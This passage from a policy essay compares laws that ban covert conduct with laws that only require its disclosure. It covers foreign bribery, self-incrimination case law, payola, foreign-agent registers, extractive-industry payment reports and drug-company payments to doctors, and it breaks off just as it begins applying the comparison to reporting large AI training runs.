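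He was right that a ban discourages reports, but combining a ban with a duty to report can still deter bribery. Suppose again that a company would gain $10 million from a bribe and that the penalty for not reporting it is $50 million. The law now also bans the bribe, and a company that reports one will certainly pay a $50 million penalty for it. Reporting would leave the company $40 million worse off, so it will never report. But if the authorities catch 30% of the companies that stay silent, staying silent would leave it $5 million worse off on average. The company therefore does best by not paying the bribe, so the law deters it even though the government receives no reports.

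If the authorities catch only 5% of bribes, the company pays the bribe, hides it and gains $7.5 million on average, just as it would under a ban or a reporting duty alone. If they catch 30%, combining the two can deter more than a reporting duty alone. In the earlier example where reporting cost a company only $8 million in lost business, the company paid the bribe, reported it and kept $2 million, an option that adding a ban would remove.

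When the law punishes the bribes it requires companies to disclose, the government loses information. Ford's bill was meant to give foreign prosecutors and voters the names of corrupt officials, but companies that were afraid to report would not provide any. Honest companies would still report their consultants' fees, so a missing report would still be suspicious. But a company that had paid a bribe would probably report it as a fee, and prosecutors would again have to prove what the money was for. Under such a law, they might find it hard to catch 30% of violators.

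Richardson's objection also applied to the Task Force's own plan. As TIME's *The Double Damn* explained, a company that confessed would escape prosecution at home but could face it in the country where it had paid the bribe. Companies that feared foreign prosecution had a reason to hide their bribes, while those that didn't might have reported them, but the threat would have done little to stop them from paying.

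### Bribes that have already been paid

The missing information matters most when deterrence has failed. Suppose a company discovers that one of its salesmen paid a bribe three years ago. It already has the $10 million, so it only has to compare the $50 million cost of reporting with the $15 million expected penalty for silence. It therefore doesn't report the bribe, and the official who took it stays in his job.

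A safe harbour, which lowers the penalty for people who report truthfully, can change that decision. The table assumes that the authorities catch 30% of silent companies and that reporting costs nothing apart from the penalty.

| Penalty after a truthful report | Company deciding whether to bribe | Company that has already paid |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | Refrains | Stays silent |
| $12 million | Refrains | Reports |
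| None | Pays and reports | Reports |

The $12 million penalty works in both cases because it is more than the gain from the bribe and less than the expected penalty for silence. This applies the self-reporting model described earlier to a ban. If the authorities catch only 5% of silent companies, the penalty would have to be below $2.5 million to attract reports, which is far too low to deter a $10 million bribe.

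### The privilege against self-incrimination

In the United States, an individual may have a constitutional right not to report, because the Fifth Amendment bars the government from compelling anyone to be a witness against himself in a criminal case.

The leading decision concerned a federal law that taxed illegal gambling and required people in the business to register with the Internal Revenue Service. Quimbee's *Marchetti v. United States* explains that the IRS generally passed these records to law enforcement. A court convicted a gambler named Marchetti of failing to register and pay the tax. In 1968 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the privilege against self-incrimination barred his prosecution, because registering would have had the "direct and unmistakable consequence" of incriminating him. The government could still tax unlawful activity, but it could not punish a gambler for failing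 to identify himself if he relied on the privilege. The ruling partly overturned two decisions from the 1950s.

The U.S. Supreme Court reached the same result that day in *Haynes v. United States*, which concerned a man with an unregistered sawn-off shotgun. It held that the privilege was a full defence both to failing to register such a weapon and to possessing an unregistered one. The government suggested saving the law by restricting how the authorities could use the registrations. The Court declined, as it did in *Grosso v. United States*, a companion case about the tax on bets.

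Three years later the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a duty to report in *California v. Byers* (1971). California required a driver involved in an accident that damaged property to stop and give his name and address. Prosecutors charged Byers with overtaking unsafely and with failing to stop. The California Supreme Court had applied a test from *Marchetti* and had found that obeying the law would create "substantial hazards of self-incrimination".

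In *California v. Byers*, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the accident law by five votes to four. Four of the five justices in the majority reasoned that the gambling tax was aimed at a "highly selective group inherently suspect of criminal activities", whereas the accident law applied to every driver, and most accidents involve no crime. The Court noted that every state had a similar law. A dissenting opinion objected that this driver ran a serious risk of incriminating himself, whatever was true of drivers in general.

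The constitutional historian Leonard Levy (1986) draws the same distinction in *Marchetti v. United States*, pointing out that everyone has to file a tax return, so filing one does not mark anybody as a suspect. On this reasoning, a law that requires people to report only their bribes looks like the gambling register, while one that requires them to report every large payment connected with a foreign government looks more like the accident law, since most of the people reporting would have done nothing wrong. The broad duty in the final version of Ford's bill would therefore have made a combined regime easier to defend in court, although someone who had paid a bribe might still have invoked the privilege.

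Companies have no Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination. Klaw (2012), in *A New Strategy for Preventing Bribery and Extortion in International Business Transactions*, cites Supreme Court decisions denying it to them. Congress could therefore require a company to report what it knew about its own crime. The manager who arranged the bribe could still refuse to testify about it.

A person also usually cannot refuse to answer for fear of prosecution abroad. The Supreme Court decided this in 1998, in the case of a man facing deportation who feared that Lithuania, Israel or Germany would prosecute him for his activities during the Second World War. The Court left open what would happen if the United States and another country had similar laws against an international crime, and the United States granted immunity to collect evidence for the other country's prosecutors. A law that permitted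 bribery abroad but required people to report it, and required that the reports be shared with foreign governments, would come close to that situation.

### Protecting the person who reports

A legislature can require disclosure without violating the privilege against self-incrimination by granting people immunity from prosecution for what they report. It can also allow the prosecution but bar the government from using the report as evidence. Congress took the second approach with firearms later in 1968, when it rewrote the law to stop prosecutors from using a registration against the person who filed it for an earlier or simultaneous offence. The Supreme Court upheld the new version in *United States v. Freed* (1971).

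Both kinds of protection weaken the ban. If prosecutors can't use a company's report and have only a 5% chance of proving the bribe from other evidence, the company can pay the bribe, report it and still keep $7.5 million on average, unless it loses more than that through publicity or lawsuits. A reduced fine of $12 million would still deter the bribe, but it suits companies better than individuals, because a person who reports a crime in return for a smaller punishment has still incriminated himself.

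In 2011 the economist Kaushik Basu, then chief economic adviser to India's finance ministry, argued that giving immunity to people who pay bribes could prevent some bribes. He was referring to what he called harassment bribes, which people pay to get something they are already entitled to. Suppose a customs clerk refuses to release a shopkeeper's goods until she pays him $200, although her papers are in order. If paying is a crime, both of them have reason to keep quiet afterwards. Basu would give the shopkeeper full immunity and continue to punish the clerk. Once she has her goods, she can report him and try to get her money back. The clerk can foresee this, so he is less likely to ask for a bribe. If a conviction would cost him $5,000 in fines and lost wages, a 4% chance of conviction is enough to offset the $200 bribe.

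A shopkeeper who reports a clerk for taking a bribe may need the same clerk next month, however. *Letting the Briber Go Free* (2014), by Klaus Abbink and three colleagues, tested Basu's idea of immunity for bribe payers in a laboratory game between officials and people who needed something from them. The researchers varied whether payers were immune, whether they got their money back, and whether officials could retaliate. Immunity could reduce bribery substantially, but it worked less well when payers had little to gain from reporting or when officials could punish them for it. The players risked only small sums, and a real official can probably do far more damage to somebody who reports him.

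Immunity is harder to justify for bribes that buy an undeserved favour. Christoph Engel, Sebastian Goerg and Gaoneng Yu ran the same experiment on this kind of bribery in Bonn and Shanghai. When payers faced a milder punishment than officials, they were more likely to report, but officials were also more likely to grant the improper favour than under equal punishment. One likely reason is that a payer who has little to fear can press an official to deliver the favour by threatening to report him if he takes the money and does nothing.

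### Klaw's proposal

Klaw, a law professor, wanted to extend Basu's idea to all foreign bribery, including large bribes for contracts. He proposed six changes to American law that were meant to work together:

- Paying a foreign official would no longer be a crime.
- American companies and citizens, and foreign companies registered with the SEC, would have to report every request for a bribe, and any payment to a foreign official or an intermediary above a threshold.
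- Anyone who reported truthfully would be safe from American prosecution. Victims of extortion would also be safe from lawsuits.
- The government would publish reports of willing bribes, and competitors could sue the payer for substantial damages.
- American prosecutors could charge the officials who took bribes if their own governments were unwilling or unable to do so.
- Companies that paid under extortion to protect an existing business could recover their losses.

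He modeled his proposal on the suspicious activity reports that banks file. A company would have up to 60 days to file, and the threshold might be about $5,000. It would name everyone involved, state whether it had paid willingly, and have its top executives sign the report. The report would stay confidential while the government checked it. Companies that failed to report would face severe penalties.

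Klaw's strongest argument concerns extortion. When Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the Senate committee thought a company could pay to stop someone from dynamiting its oil rig, but not to enter a market or win a contract. A federal judge agreed in 2008, so a company has no defence if an official threatens it only with financial ruin. Victims may not get their money back either. After an American jury convicted Pavel Lazarenko, a former prime minister of Ukraine who had demanded half of companies' profits, a court awarded one of his victims $19 million. An appeals court cancelled the award because the victim had later joined the scheme and profited from it.

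The proposal depends heavily on separating willing payers from unwilling ones, and every company would want to be called unwilling. Klaw would put the burden of proof on the payer and punish false claims. But investigators would have to find out what an official had said in private in another country, and Richardson expected them to lack that kind of evidence. Klaw also suggests that many leading companies must have been coerced, because their products were good enough to succeed without bribes. This inference is weak because Lockheed made good aircraft too, and the Task Force found that aircraft companies had often paid to gain an advantage over other American manufacturers.

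Companies that bribed willingly would also have little reason to report. Reporting would protect them from American prosecutors but expose them to foreign prison sentences, cancelled contracts and lawsuits from competitors. If those risks came to $30 million and the expected penalty for silence was $15 million, a company that had already paid a bribe would stay silent. Klaw himself thinks a company that stays silent is very unlikely to be caught. His safe harbour would therefore do more to encourage reports from victims of extortion than from companies that had set out to buy a contract.

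Klaw leaves open some questions about the lawsuits, such as how strong a competitor's proof would have to be that it lost the contract because of the bribe. He acknowledges that companies would have less reason to refuse a demand for a bribe if they could recover the money later, but thinks it is often better for them to pay, save the business and let prosecutors pursue the official.

The OECD Convention is a more immediate obstacle, because the United States could not legalise payment without breaking the treaty or persuading the other members to change it. Other exporting countries might then legalise bribery too. Congress has adopted a version of only one of the six proposals, in the 2023 law that allows prosecutors to charge foreign officials who demand bribes.

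### Leniency for companies that come forward

As a compromise, the United States makes paying a bribe a crime but leaves reporting it voluntary, and a company that reports can expect leniency. In March 2026 the Justice Department extended this approach to all corporate crime except antitrust offences. According to *Department of Justice Releases First-Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy for All Criminal Cases*, prosecutors will not charge a company that voluntarily discloses misconduct, remedies it and cooperates fully, unless there are aggravating circumstances.

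A company that qualifies under the Justice Department's self-disclosure policy pays no criminal penalty and does not have to accept an outside monitor, according to Davis Polk's *DOJ announces self-disclosure policy for all criminal cases*. The disclosure must be prompt and in good faith, according to JD Supra's *Department of Justice Releases Nationwide Corporate Enforcement Policy*. Prosecutors may still choose not to charge when there are aggravating circumstances, such as repeated offences or misconduct that was widespread or especially serious. A company that narrowly fails to qualify can still get a smaller fine, though Mondaq's *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* notes that the discount is less generous than before.

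Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) describes how the new policy builds on one that the department's Criminal Division revised in May 2025. Under the earlier policy, companies that avoided prosecution still had to give up their profits from the crime. In August 2025, for example, the department declined to prosecute the insurer Liberty Mutual, which had reported bribes by its Indian subsidiary, but the company had to give up about $4.7 million.

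Leniency for the company is meant to help prosecutors reach the people who committed the crime. Arlen (2022) argues in *Countering Capture* that deterrence requires that companies not profit from their employees' crimes and that the employees face a real risk of punishment. Prosecutors often can't identify the guilty employees without the company's evidence, and the company can investigate itself more cheaply than the state can. Relying on the company also avoids much of the constitutional difficulty, because it has no privilege against self-incrimination and supplies evidence that its employees could refuse to give.

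Prosecutors may be too lenient in exchange for this information. In *The Government's Prioritization of Information over Sanction*, Martinez (2020) argues that American officials routinely accept lighter penalties to keep companies providing information, and then fail to share what they learn in ways that would help other companies prevent similar crimes. One of her examples is Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin. Prosecutors who had investigated the company recommended felony charges against its executives, but the Justice Department settled for less severe action and $600 million in payments. In 2020, Purdue pleaded guilty to further crimes over its opioid sales.

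The evidence on whether leniency brings companies forward is old and thin. Klaw cites a study that found 22 companies that had clearly volunteered information about their own violations of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act between the late 1990s and 2007. They accounted for about a fifth of enforcement actions in that period. Half of them had faced action against the company or its employees by the time of the study, and eight more did so later, bringing the total to 86%. Johnson & Johnson paid $70 million in penalties and surrendered profits. Reporting was therefore risky, but it may not have been a mistake, since the same companies might have paid more if the authorities had found the bribes first.

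By contrast, more than 400 companies admitted questionable payments in the 1970s, before Congress banned foreign bribery. Richardson would have predicted this difference, but those companies came forward during a national scandal, and many of their payments were not bribes to foreign officials. Peru's leniency for cartels also fits his view, since nobody sought it until after Peru repealed the criminal penalty.

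The 2026 policy deals with one of Klaw's complaints, that companies could not tell in advance what they would gain by confessing. It doesn't protect them from private lawsuits or foreign prosecutors, and it cannot make up for a low chance of detection. If a company must hand over its $10 million profit when it reports, and the penalty for a hidden bribe is $50 million, reporting is cheaper only if the company's chance of being caught otherwise is more than one in five. The Justice Department made its offer after deep cuts to its foreign bribery unit.

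## What happens when the law allows the act but punishes secrecy?

Congress never passed President Ford's bill, so nobody knows how many companies would have stopped paying foreign officials if the law had only required them to report the payments. But governments have taken the same approach to other covert conduct. In the United States, a record company may pay a radio station to play a song, and a lobbyist may work for a foreign government, as long as they disclose it. American drug companies have to report what they pay doctors, and European and Canadian oil and mining companies have to publish what they pay governments.

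| Activity | What people must disclose | Who receives it | Maximum penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for airplay (US, 1960) | The payment and who made it | The station, then its listeners | One year in prison and $10,000 |
| Working for a foreign client (US, 1938) | The client, the activities and the money | The Justice Department and the public | Five years in prison and $250,000 |
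| Working for a foreign power (UK, 2025) | The arrangement and the activities | The government and, for political work, the public | Five years in prison |
| Extracting oil, gas or minerals (Canada, 2015) | Payments to each government, by project and type | The public | C$250,000 for each day |
| Paying doctors (US, 2010) | Each payment and the doctor's name | A federal agency, then the public | Civil penalties of about $1 million a year |

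### Paying for airplay

In the 1950s, American record companies often paid disc jockeys to play their records, a practice known as payola. Stations already had to tell listeners when they were paid to broadcast something, but not when the money went to their staff. Congress changed this in 1960. Anyone who pays a station's employee for airplay, and any employee who accepts, must now tell the station, which must announce on air who paid.

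The disc jockey's employer learns of the payment before the listeners do and can dismiss him. Alan Freed, one of the best-known disc jockeys of the time, had already lost his job over such payments.

Announced payments are legal but unusual. In 1998 a record label paid a station in Portland, Oregon, $5,000 to play a song by the band Limp Bizkit 50 times, and the station told its listeners who was paying. Most labels prefer not to do this because the announcement makes a play worth much less to them. Suppose a secret play brings in $100 of extra sales, while an announced one brings in $20 because listeners treat it as an advertisement. If the station wants $50 for each play, the label will either pay in secret or not pay at all, so a law that permits announced payments works much like a ban.

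The economist Ronald Coase thought payola did little harm, and his *Payola in Radio and Television Broadcasting* (1979) gave the standard economic defence of it. According to *The “New Payola” and the American Record Industry*, he argued that playing a record advertises it, and that payola puts a price on airtime that labels would otherwise get for free.

Businesses may also have selfish reasons for wanting payola stopped. In the 1910s, music publishers formed an association to stop one another from paying performers to sing their songs, but they failed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Payola Case* quotes the legal scholar Josh Wright, who was not surprised that publishers would want to agree not to advertise.

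Reidel (2010), in *The FCC's Anti-Payola Enforcement*, asked why songwriters should face these rules when McDonald's and the insurer Geico can buy more airtime than Taylor Swift gets. One answer is that listeners recognise a Geico advertisement, whereas a song the label has secretly paid for sounds like the disc jockey's own choice. Coase's argument is a good reason to let labels pay, but a weaker one for letting stations hide the payments. Reidel would reply that the practice benefits audiences anyway, and that a listener who dislikes the song can change the station.

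Federal prosecutors brought few cases under the 1960 law, and the record companies adapted to it by hiring independent promoters to get songs on the air and taking care not to learn how the promoters did it. Darman had expected companies to use foreign agents in the same way if Congress banned bribery.

The larger penalties came much later. In 2005 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, accused Sony BMG of giving stations and their staff trips, electronics and other benefits in return for airplay, and the company paid $10 million to settle. Two years later four large radio companies paid a total of $12.5 million to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters. Some of the benefits had gone to the stations themselves, so requiring employees to tell their managers about such benefits would have achieved little.

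### Working for a foreign government

Congress passed the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) in 1938 to counter Nazi propaganda. It left the propaganda legal but hoped to deter it with a "spotlight of pitiless publicity," a phrase that Caplin & Drysdale's *Your Guide to Foreign Agents Registration Act Rules* quotes from a House report. Leaving it legal also spared officials from deciding which political opinions counted as propaganda.

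The Act now applies mostly to lobbyists and public relations firms. Anyone who does political work in the United States at the request of a foreign government, party, company or individual must register with the Justice Department within 10 days, unless an exemption applies. The agent must then file an update every six months and send the department copies of any material for the public within 48 hours. Mondaq's *Southern District Of Florida Sees Rare FARA Conviction* gives the Act's own maximum fine as $10,000, but a general law on criminal fines raises it to $250,000.

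Prosecutors must prove that the agent was acting for the foreign client, which the two may have arranged in private, and that he broke the law wilfully, though they need not prove that his message was false or harmful. *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2026), a review by the law firm Saul Ewing, gives the test for wilfulness as whether he knew that the law forbade his conduct. Proof can therefore be nearly as hard to find as in a bribery case. A jury convicted a business partner of Michael Flynn, Trump's first national security adviser, of acting as an undisclosed agent of Turkey. Fox News' *Trump flips script on left, maneuvers to use foreign influence law against* reports that the conviction was overturned and that the Justice Department dropped the case.

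A related law, Section 951, makes it a crime to act for a foreign government without first notifying the Attorney General. Mondaq's *FARA's Future* explains that prosecutors have sometimes added this charge in spy cases because it does not require them to prove that the accused passed on defence secrets. In May 2026 Eileen Wang, the mayor of Arcadia, California, pleaded guilty to the offence. Before her election, she helped run a news website for Chinese Americans that published what Chinese officials told it to. She faces up to ten years in prison for work that Section 951 would have allowed if she had given notice.

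The government hardly enforced FARA for most of the law's history. Prosecutors brought seven criminal cases between 1966 and 2015. When the Justice Department's inspector general audited the system in 2016, registrations had been falling for decades. The inspector general attributed the decline to several causes, including registration fees, broad exemptions, weak powers to make people hand over information, and the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, which let some agents register as ordinary lobbyists instead.

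Congress had already seen another disclosure law fail for similar reasons. US Congress' *Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995* (1995) reprints a 1994 report on an earlier version of the bill, in which negotiators from both chambers found that the existing lobbying laws were ineffective. They blamed unclear wording, weak enforcement and a lack of guidance about who had to register.

Enforcement increased sharply after the audit. According to Fox News, the Justice Department charged more than 20 people and organisations under FARA in 2018. In one of the best-known cases, Paul Manafort, who had chaired Trump's 2016 campaign, pleaded guilty over his work for Ukraine.

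The government can also ask a court to order someone to register. But in 2024 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case against the casino owner Steve Wynn, that the duty to register ends when the agent stops working for the foreign client. The government therefore can't make an agent disclose work that he kept secret until it was finished. It can still prosecute him for five years after his last act, but it must prove that he broke the law wilfully. Senator Charles Grassley has proposed a bill that would let the Attorney General order people to register for past work.

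Even someone the government has identified might not register. In 2020 the Justice Department told AJ+, an American affiliate of the broadcaster Al Jazeera, to register within 30 days. Mondaq's *FARA Enforcement Update* (2025) counted 1,879 days since then without a registration or a lawsuit.

In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi limited criminal charges under FARA and Section 951 to conduct "similar to more traditional espionage by foreign government actors". King & Spalding's *Trump's DOJ Rolls Back Enforcement of the Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2025) pointed out that, read literally, this could exclude people who spread a foreign government's message rather than steal information for it. Congress had those people in mind when it passed FARA in 1938.

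The Justice Department brought no significant new FARA prosecutions that year. It also dropped foreign-agent charges against Representative Henry Cuellar, citing Bondi's policy. Prosecutors had accused Cuellar of taking bribes from Azerbaijan and a Mexican bank. Trump later pardoned him on the remaining charges.

Registrations nevertheless rose slightly in 2025, according to Saul Ewing. A lobbying firm with other clients to reassure has good reason to register even when prosecution is unlikely, and a later administration could still bring charges. But people who want to hide their work were never on the register, so the number of registrations is weak evidence about them.

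Prosecutors have continued some older cases. In May 2026 a jury in Miami convicted David Rivera, a former congressman, and his associate Esther Nuhfer of secretly lobbying for Venezuela's government in connection with a $50 million contract. Nuhfer received five years in prison and a $4.7 million fine. Another jury could not agree whether Linda Sun, a former aide to two governors of New York, had secretly worked for China. Jury selection for her second trial is due in January 2027.

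The Justice Department issued a public warning in September 2026 about the penalties for failing to register under FARA. In September 2025, Trump had told the FBI's terrorism task forces to look for violations by groups and individuals that have foreign ties and support political violence. Fox News describes FARA as a potential weapon in his campaign against left-wing activist networks. When a duty covers many people but is rarely enforced, prosecutors have wide freedom to choose whom to charge, and each party has accused the other of abusing it.

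Six American states passed their own laws on foreign influence in 2025, and most of these laws require registration. Texas went further by requiring people who lobby its legislature or executive for a "foreign adversary" to register, while also banning them from accepting payment from one. A paid lobbyist who registered honestly would therefore be confessing to an offence, which is the difficulty Richardson raised about foreign bribery.

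### Britain's register

Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme came into force on 1 July 2025. According to DLA Piper (2026), it has two tiers. People who try to influence British politics for any foreign power must register under the political tier, normally within 28 days of making the arrangement. The enhanced tier covers a much wider range of activities and has a 10-day deadline, but it applies only to people acting for Russia, Iran or bodies they control. The government has been considering whether to add some Chinese state-owned entities.

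The government's *Guidance on the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme enhanced tier* states that the scheme does not prevent any activity as long as the arrangements are transparent. But this transparency is mostly towards the state, since officials publish enhanced-tier registrations only if they concern political influence. The tier probably helps investigators most. If they find someone working for Russia who has not registered, they can act without proving that he was spying.

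The public register had 11 entries on 5 March 2026, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* (2026). Shipton (2026), in *The US and Israel pose the biggest threat to British democracy*, had expected hundreds, because lobbying is a large industry in Britain. He found two entries each for Bosnia and Herzegovina and Qatar, and one each for seven others, including Libya, Taiwan and St Lucia. There were none for the United States, China or Israel.

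Eleven is a small number, but it is hard to interpret. Many lobbyists may have worked for foreign companies rather than governments, some may not have known about the scheme, which was eight months old, and others may have ignored it. Prosecutions would help show which explanation is right, but in April 2026 the government declined to say how many there had been. According to Parallel Parliament, the government promised to give the numbers in an annual report after 30 June.

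Canada opened a similar register on 4 August 2026. The Government of Canada's *Registry of foreign influence activities* also lists what officials have done about violations, so Canadians can see whether the law is being enforced.

### Payments by oil and mining companies

Governments with large reserves of oil or minerals often receive less for them than they should. A company may bribe an official to accept a low royalty, or negotiate better than an understaffed ministry. Since 2014 European countries and Canada have required their oil, gas and mining companies to publish what they pay governments each year.

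The reports must name the government body that received the money and break the payments down by project and type, such as taxes, royalties and licence fees. The reporting threshold is €100,000 in Europe and C$100,000 in Canada. A bribe would not appear in such a report, but the report would show the low royalty the company received in return. Campaigners can compare that royalty with what other companies pay and ask why it is so low.

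Rauter (2020), in *The Effect of Mandatory Extraction Payment Disclosures on Corporate Payment and Investment*, tested whether the companies changed their behaviour. The rules took effect at different times between 2014 and 2017 and did not apply to companies based and listed elsewhere. Rauter could therefore compare companies that had to disclose with others extracting the same resource in the same country in the same year. He took the payment data from reports by 13 host countries for 2010 to 2016, which covered both groups.

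Companies subject to disclosure rules increased their payments to host governments by about 12% relative to other companies. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, so the rules probably caused much of the difference. The increase was larger for companies that campaigners had already attacked or that received heavy press coverage. It was also larger in corrupt countries and for companies that made more payments of the kinds local officials can adjust in return for a bribe.

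This pattern fits Rauter's explanation that companies feared public shaming. Global Witness, a campaign group, had written a handbook on finding suspicious payments in the reports and trained journalists and activists to use it. But Rauter could not observe bribes, so his results do not show how much of the extra money came from companies that had stopped paying them.

Disclosure also had drawbacks. New investment in host countries by companies that had to publish their payments fell by 28% relative to investment by companies that did not. This figure overstates how much the disclosing companies cut their own investment, because their competitors increased theirs at the same time. In African licence auctions, the disclosing companies made fewer bids and won fewer licences. When a licence passed to a company that did not have to disclose, output per well fell by about 3.5 percentage points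 compared with licences that went to disclosing companies.

Rauter blames the rules' uneven coverage rather than disclosure itself. By 2020 the French oil company Total was asking the SEC to impose Europe's requirements on American companies.

The United States was the first to pass such a law, in 2010. *Stag Hunt Anti-Corruption Disclosures Concerning Natural Resources* contrasts it with an international scheme that relies on host governments to publish the figures. The American law puts the duty on companies, so a government whose officials take bribes cannot block publication.

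A court threw out the SEC's first version of the detailed rules, and Congress cancelled the second. The SEC adopted a third in December 2020. Norton Rose Fulbright's *SEC adopts disclosure rules for resource extraction issuers* explains that companies must report payments of $100,000 or more, but can identify the location by province or region. Lee (2020), an SEC commissioner, objected that companies could combine payments so much that the reports would hide what anti-corruption groups needed to know. Rauter's findings support her concern. He thinks the European and Canadian reports are useful because they give details about individual projects.

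In later work, Rauter, Hans Christensen and Mark Maffett studied the ban on foreign bribery in the same industries. They measured economic activity around African mines and oil fields using satellite images of lights at night. After American enforcement increased in the mid-2000s, activity grew near sites whose owners were subject to the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act. Both the ban and the reporting rules therefore seem to have helped host countries, but the results don't show which helped more because the two studies measured different things.

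### Drug-company payments to doctors

Payments to doctors offer the closest thing to a direct comparison of disclosure and bans, because American states tried both. Drug companies spend heavily on meals, gifts and speaking fees for doctors, and critics argue that this leads doctors to prescribe expensive new drugs too often. In the 2000s some states banned or limited these gifts, others only required disclosure, and most did neither.

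*Gifts and Influence* (Marissa King and Peter Bearman, 2017) used 189 million prescriptions for psychiatric drugs from 2005 to 2009 to compare how quickly doctors in these states took up four newly marketed drugs. In states that banned gifts, the drugs' market shares were between 39% and 83% lower than in states without restrictions. Use of the new drugs was also lower in states with disclosure laws, but the difference was significantly smaller.

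States that ban gifts may differ from others in ways that also affect prescribing, so the laws may not explain the whole difference. But studies of individual hospitals and medical schools found effects in the same direction. Ian Larkin and colleagues (2017) studied 19 teaching hospitals that restricted gifts and visits from drug salespeople. The market share of promoted drugs fell by 1.67 percentage points, from an average of 19.3%, compared with prescriptions by similar doctors elsewhere. The effect was much smaller than in the comparison of states, partly because the study covered established drugs as well as new ones.

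The early disclosure laws were also weak. Genevieve Pham-Kanter and two colleagues (2012) found that the laws in Maine and West Virginia had little or no effect on whether doctors switched patients to cheaper generic drugs. Patients in either state could not easily find out what their own doctors had received. A later study of Massachusetts found that doctors prescribed fewer drugs after a disclosure law took effect there in 2009, compared with doctors just across the state border. But Massachusetts restricted gifts at the same time, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two measures.

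Congress made disclosure national in 2010 with the Physician Payments Sunshine Act, which requires drug and medical device companies to report their payments to doctors. Since September 2014, a federal agency has published these payments on a website where anyone can look up a doctor by name. Even a lunch worth little more than $10 may have to be reported. Separate laws make it a crime to pay doctors for prescribing drugs to patients in federal health programmes, and disclosing such a payment does not make it legal.

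The government has seldom punished companies for failing to report. In 2020 the device maker Medtronic paid about $1.1 million over unreported payments. This was part of a larger settlement about events at a restaurant owned by a surgeon who used Medtronic's products.

Pham-Kanter and other colleagues surveyed American adults around the time the website opened and matched their doctors to the published payments. About 65% had recently seen a doctor who had taken money from industry, but only 12% knew that the information was public and 5% knew whether their own doctor had received payments.

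Telling patients directly may not change much either. In an experiment at the Cleveland Clinic, Susannah Rose and colleagues (2021) sent patients letters before their appointments about payments their doctors had received from industry. Patients who got the letters knew more about the payments, but they trusted their doctors just as much and were no more likely to miss the appointment. Changing doctors takes effort, and a patient cannot easily tell whether a payment has affected a prescription.

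### When disclosure makes advice worse

Cain (2006) argues in *Regulating Behavior off the Books* that rules on disclosing conflicts of interest can make people behave worse, and that people often follow the letter of ethical standards but not their spirit.

The best-known evidence comes from *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, who asked students to guess the value of coins in a jar. The guessers saw the jar briefly from a distance, while advisers could examine it closely and then suggest a figure. Guessers and some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate. Other advisers earned more when it was high, which gave them a reason to exaggerate.

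| Adviser's pay depends on | Guesser knows this | Average suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | Yes | About $16.50 |
| A high guess | No | About $20 |
| A high guess | Yes | About $24 |

Advisers exaggerated roughly twice as much with disclosure. They may have felt that giving fair warning freed them to pursue their own interests, or they may have expected the guessers to discount their figures. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough. With disclosure, the guessers did worse and the advisers earned more.

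The same three researchers found similar effects in 2011, when they repeated the experiment with house prices instead of coins. Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found another problem in experiments where advisers earned a bonus if people chose the worse of two lotteries. People who learned of the bonus trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would imply that the adviser was dishonest. The pressure was weaker if they heard about the bonus from someone other than the adviser or could decide in private. Disclosing a payment on a public website therefore has an advantage over having the doctor mention it in the consulting room.

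In all these experiments, the researchers assigned the conflicts of interest, so advisers could not avoid them. But a disclosure-first regime is supposed to deter people from accepting the money in the first place. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) tested this by letting advisers choose whether to have a conflict. More advisers declined the conflict when they knew they would have to disclose it, and the people they advised did better.

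This result matters more for covert conduct than the coin experiment does, because a company can decide not to pay a bribe and a lobbyist can turn down a client. The coin experiment applies better to people who keep the conflict and disclose it, such as a doctor who continues to take speaking fees. The effects might be weaker outside the laboratory, where advisers have reputations to protect and their clients have more at stake.

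### Who could act on the information?

Plume notes that people who quote Louis Brandeis on sunlight as a disinfectant usually leave out the rest of his sentence, which calls electric light "the most efficient policeman". Plume takes this to mean that publicity is not enough unless regulators also act. The oil and mining reports are a partial exception, because much of the pressure came from campaigners and journalists who had detailed figures and knew how to read them, and large companies had reason to fear bad publicity.

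Most patients did not know the reports about doctors existed, so the reports were of little use to them. Hospitals, researchers and prosecutors can make better use of the information. A prosecutor who suspects a kickback can see which doctors a company paid and compare the payments with what those doctors prescribed.

The foreign-agent registers are most useful to the officials whom agents approach. An official who knows that Venezuela is paying a lobbyist can discount what he says or refuse to meet him. But the registers list only agents who have registered, and Rivera hadn't. He lobbied Marco Rubio, then a senator, who later testified at the trial. In Britain, only the authorities can see most enhanced-tier registrations, so the public cannot act on them.

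If a radio station announced that a song had been paid for, listeners could immediately treat it as an advertisement. Labels preferred to pay in secret because of this likely reaction, and they often could, since only the label, the promoter and the station knew about the money. Oil companies had less chance of hiding what they paid because, in the countries Rauter studied, the host governments also published what they had received, and accountants compared the two sets of figures.

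## How would a disclosure-first regime for large AI training runs work?

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data. The largest use tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Large runs leave records with outsiders, much as an oil company's payments appear in the host government's accounts. The chip maker knows who bought the chips, the power company knows how much electricity they use, and if the developer rents them, a cloud provider bills for their use.

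Under a disclosure-first regime, developers could go ahead with large AI training runs but would have to report any above a certain size. Governments want to know about these runs because the resulting models might help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, or might be hard to control. Training such a model is generally legal, and nobody can reliably tell from the plans whether it will be dangerous.

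### Measuring a training run

Regulators measure the size of a training run by its "compute", the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed, in FLOP per second, is then like the car's speed.

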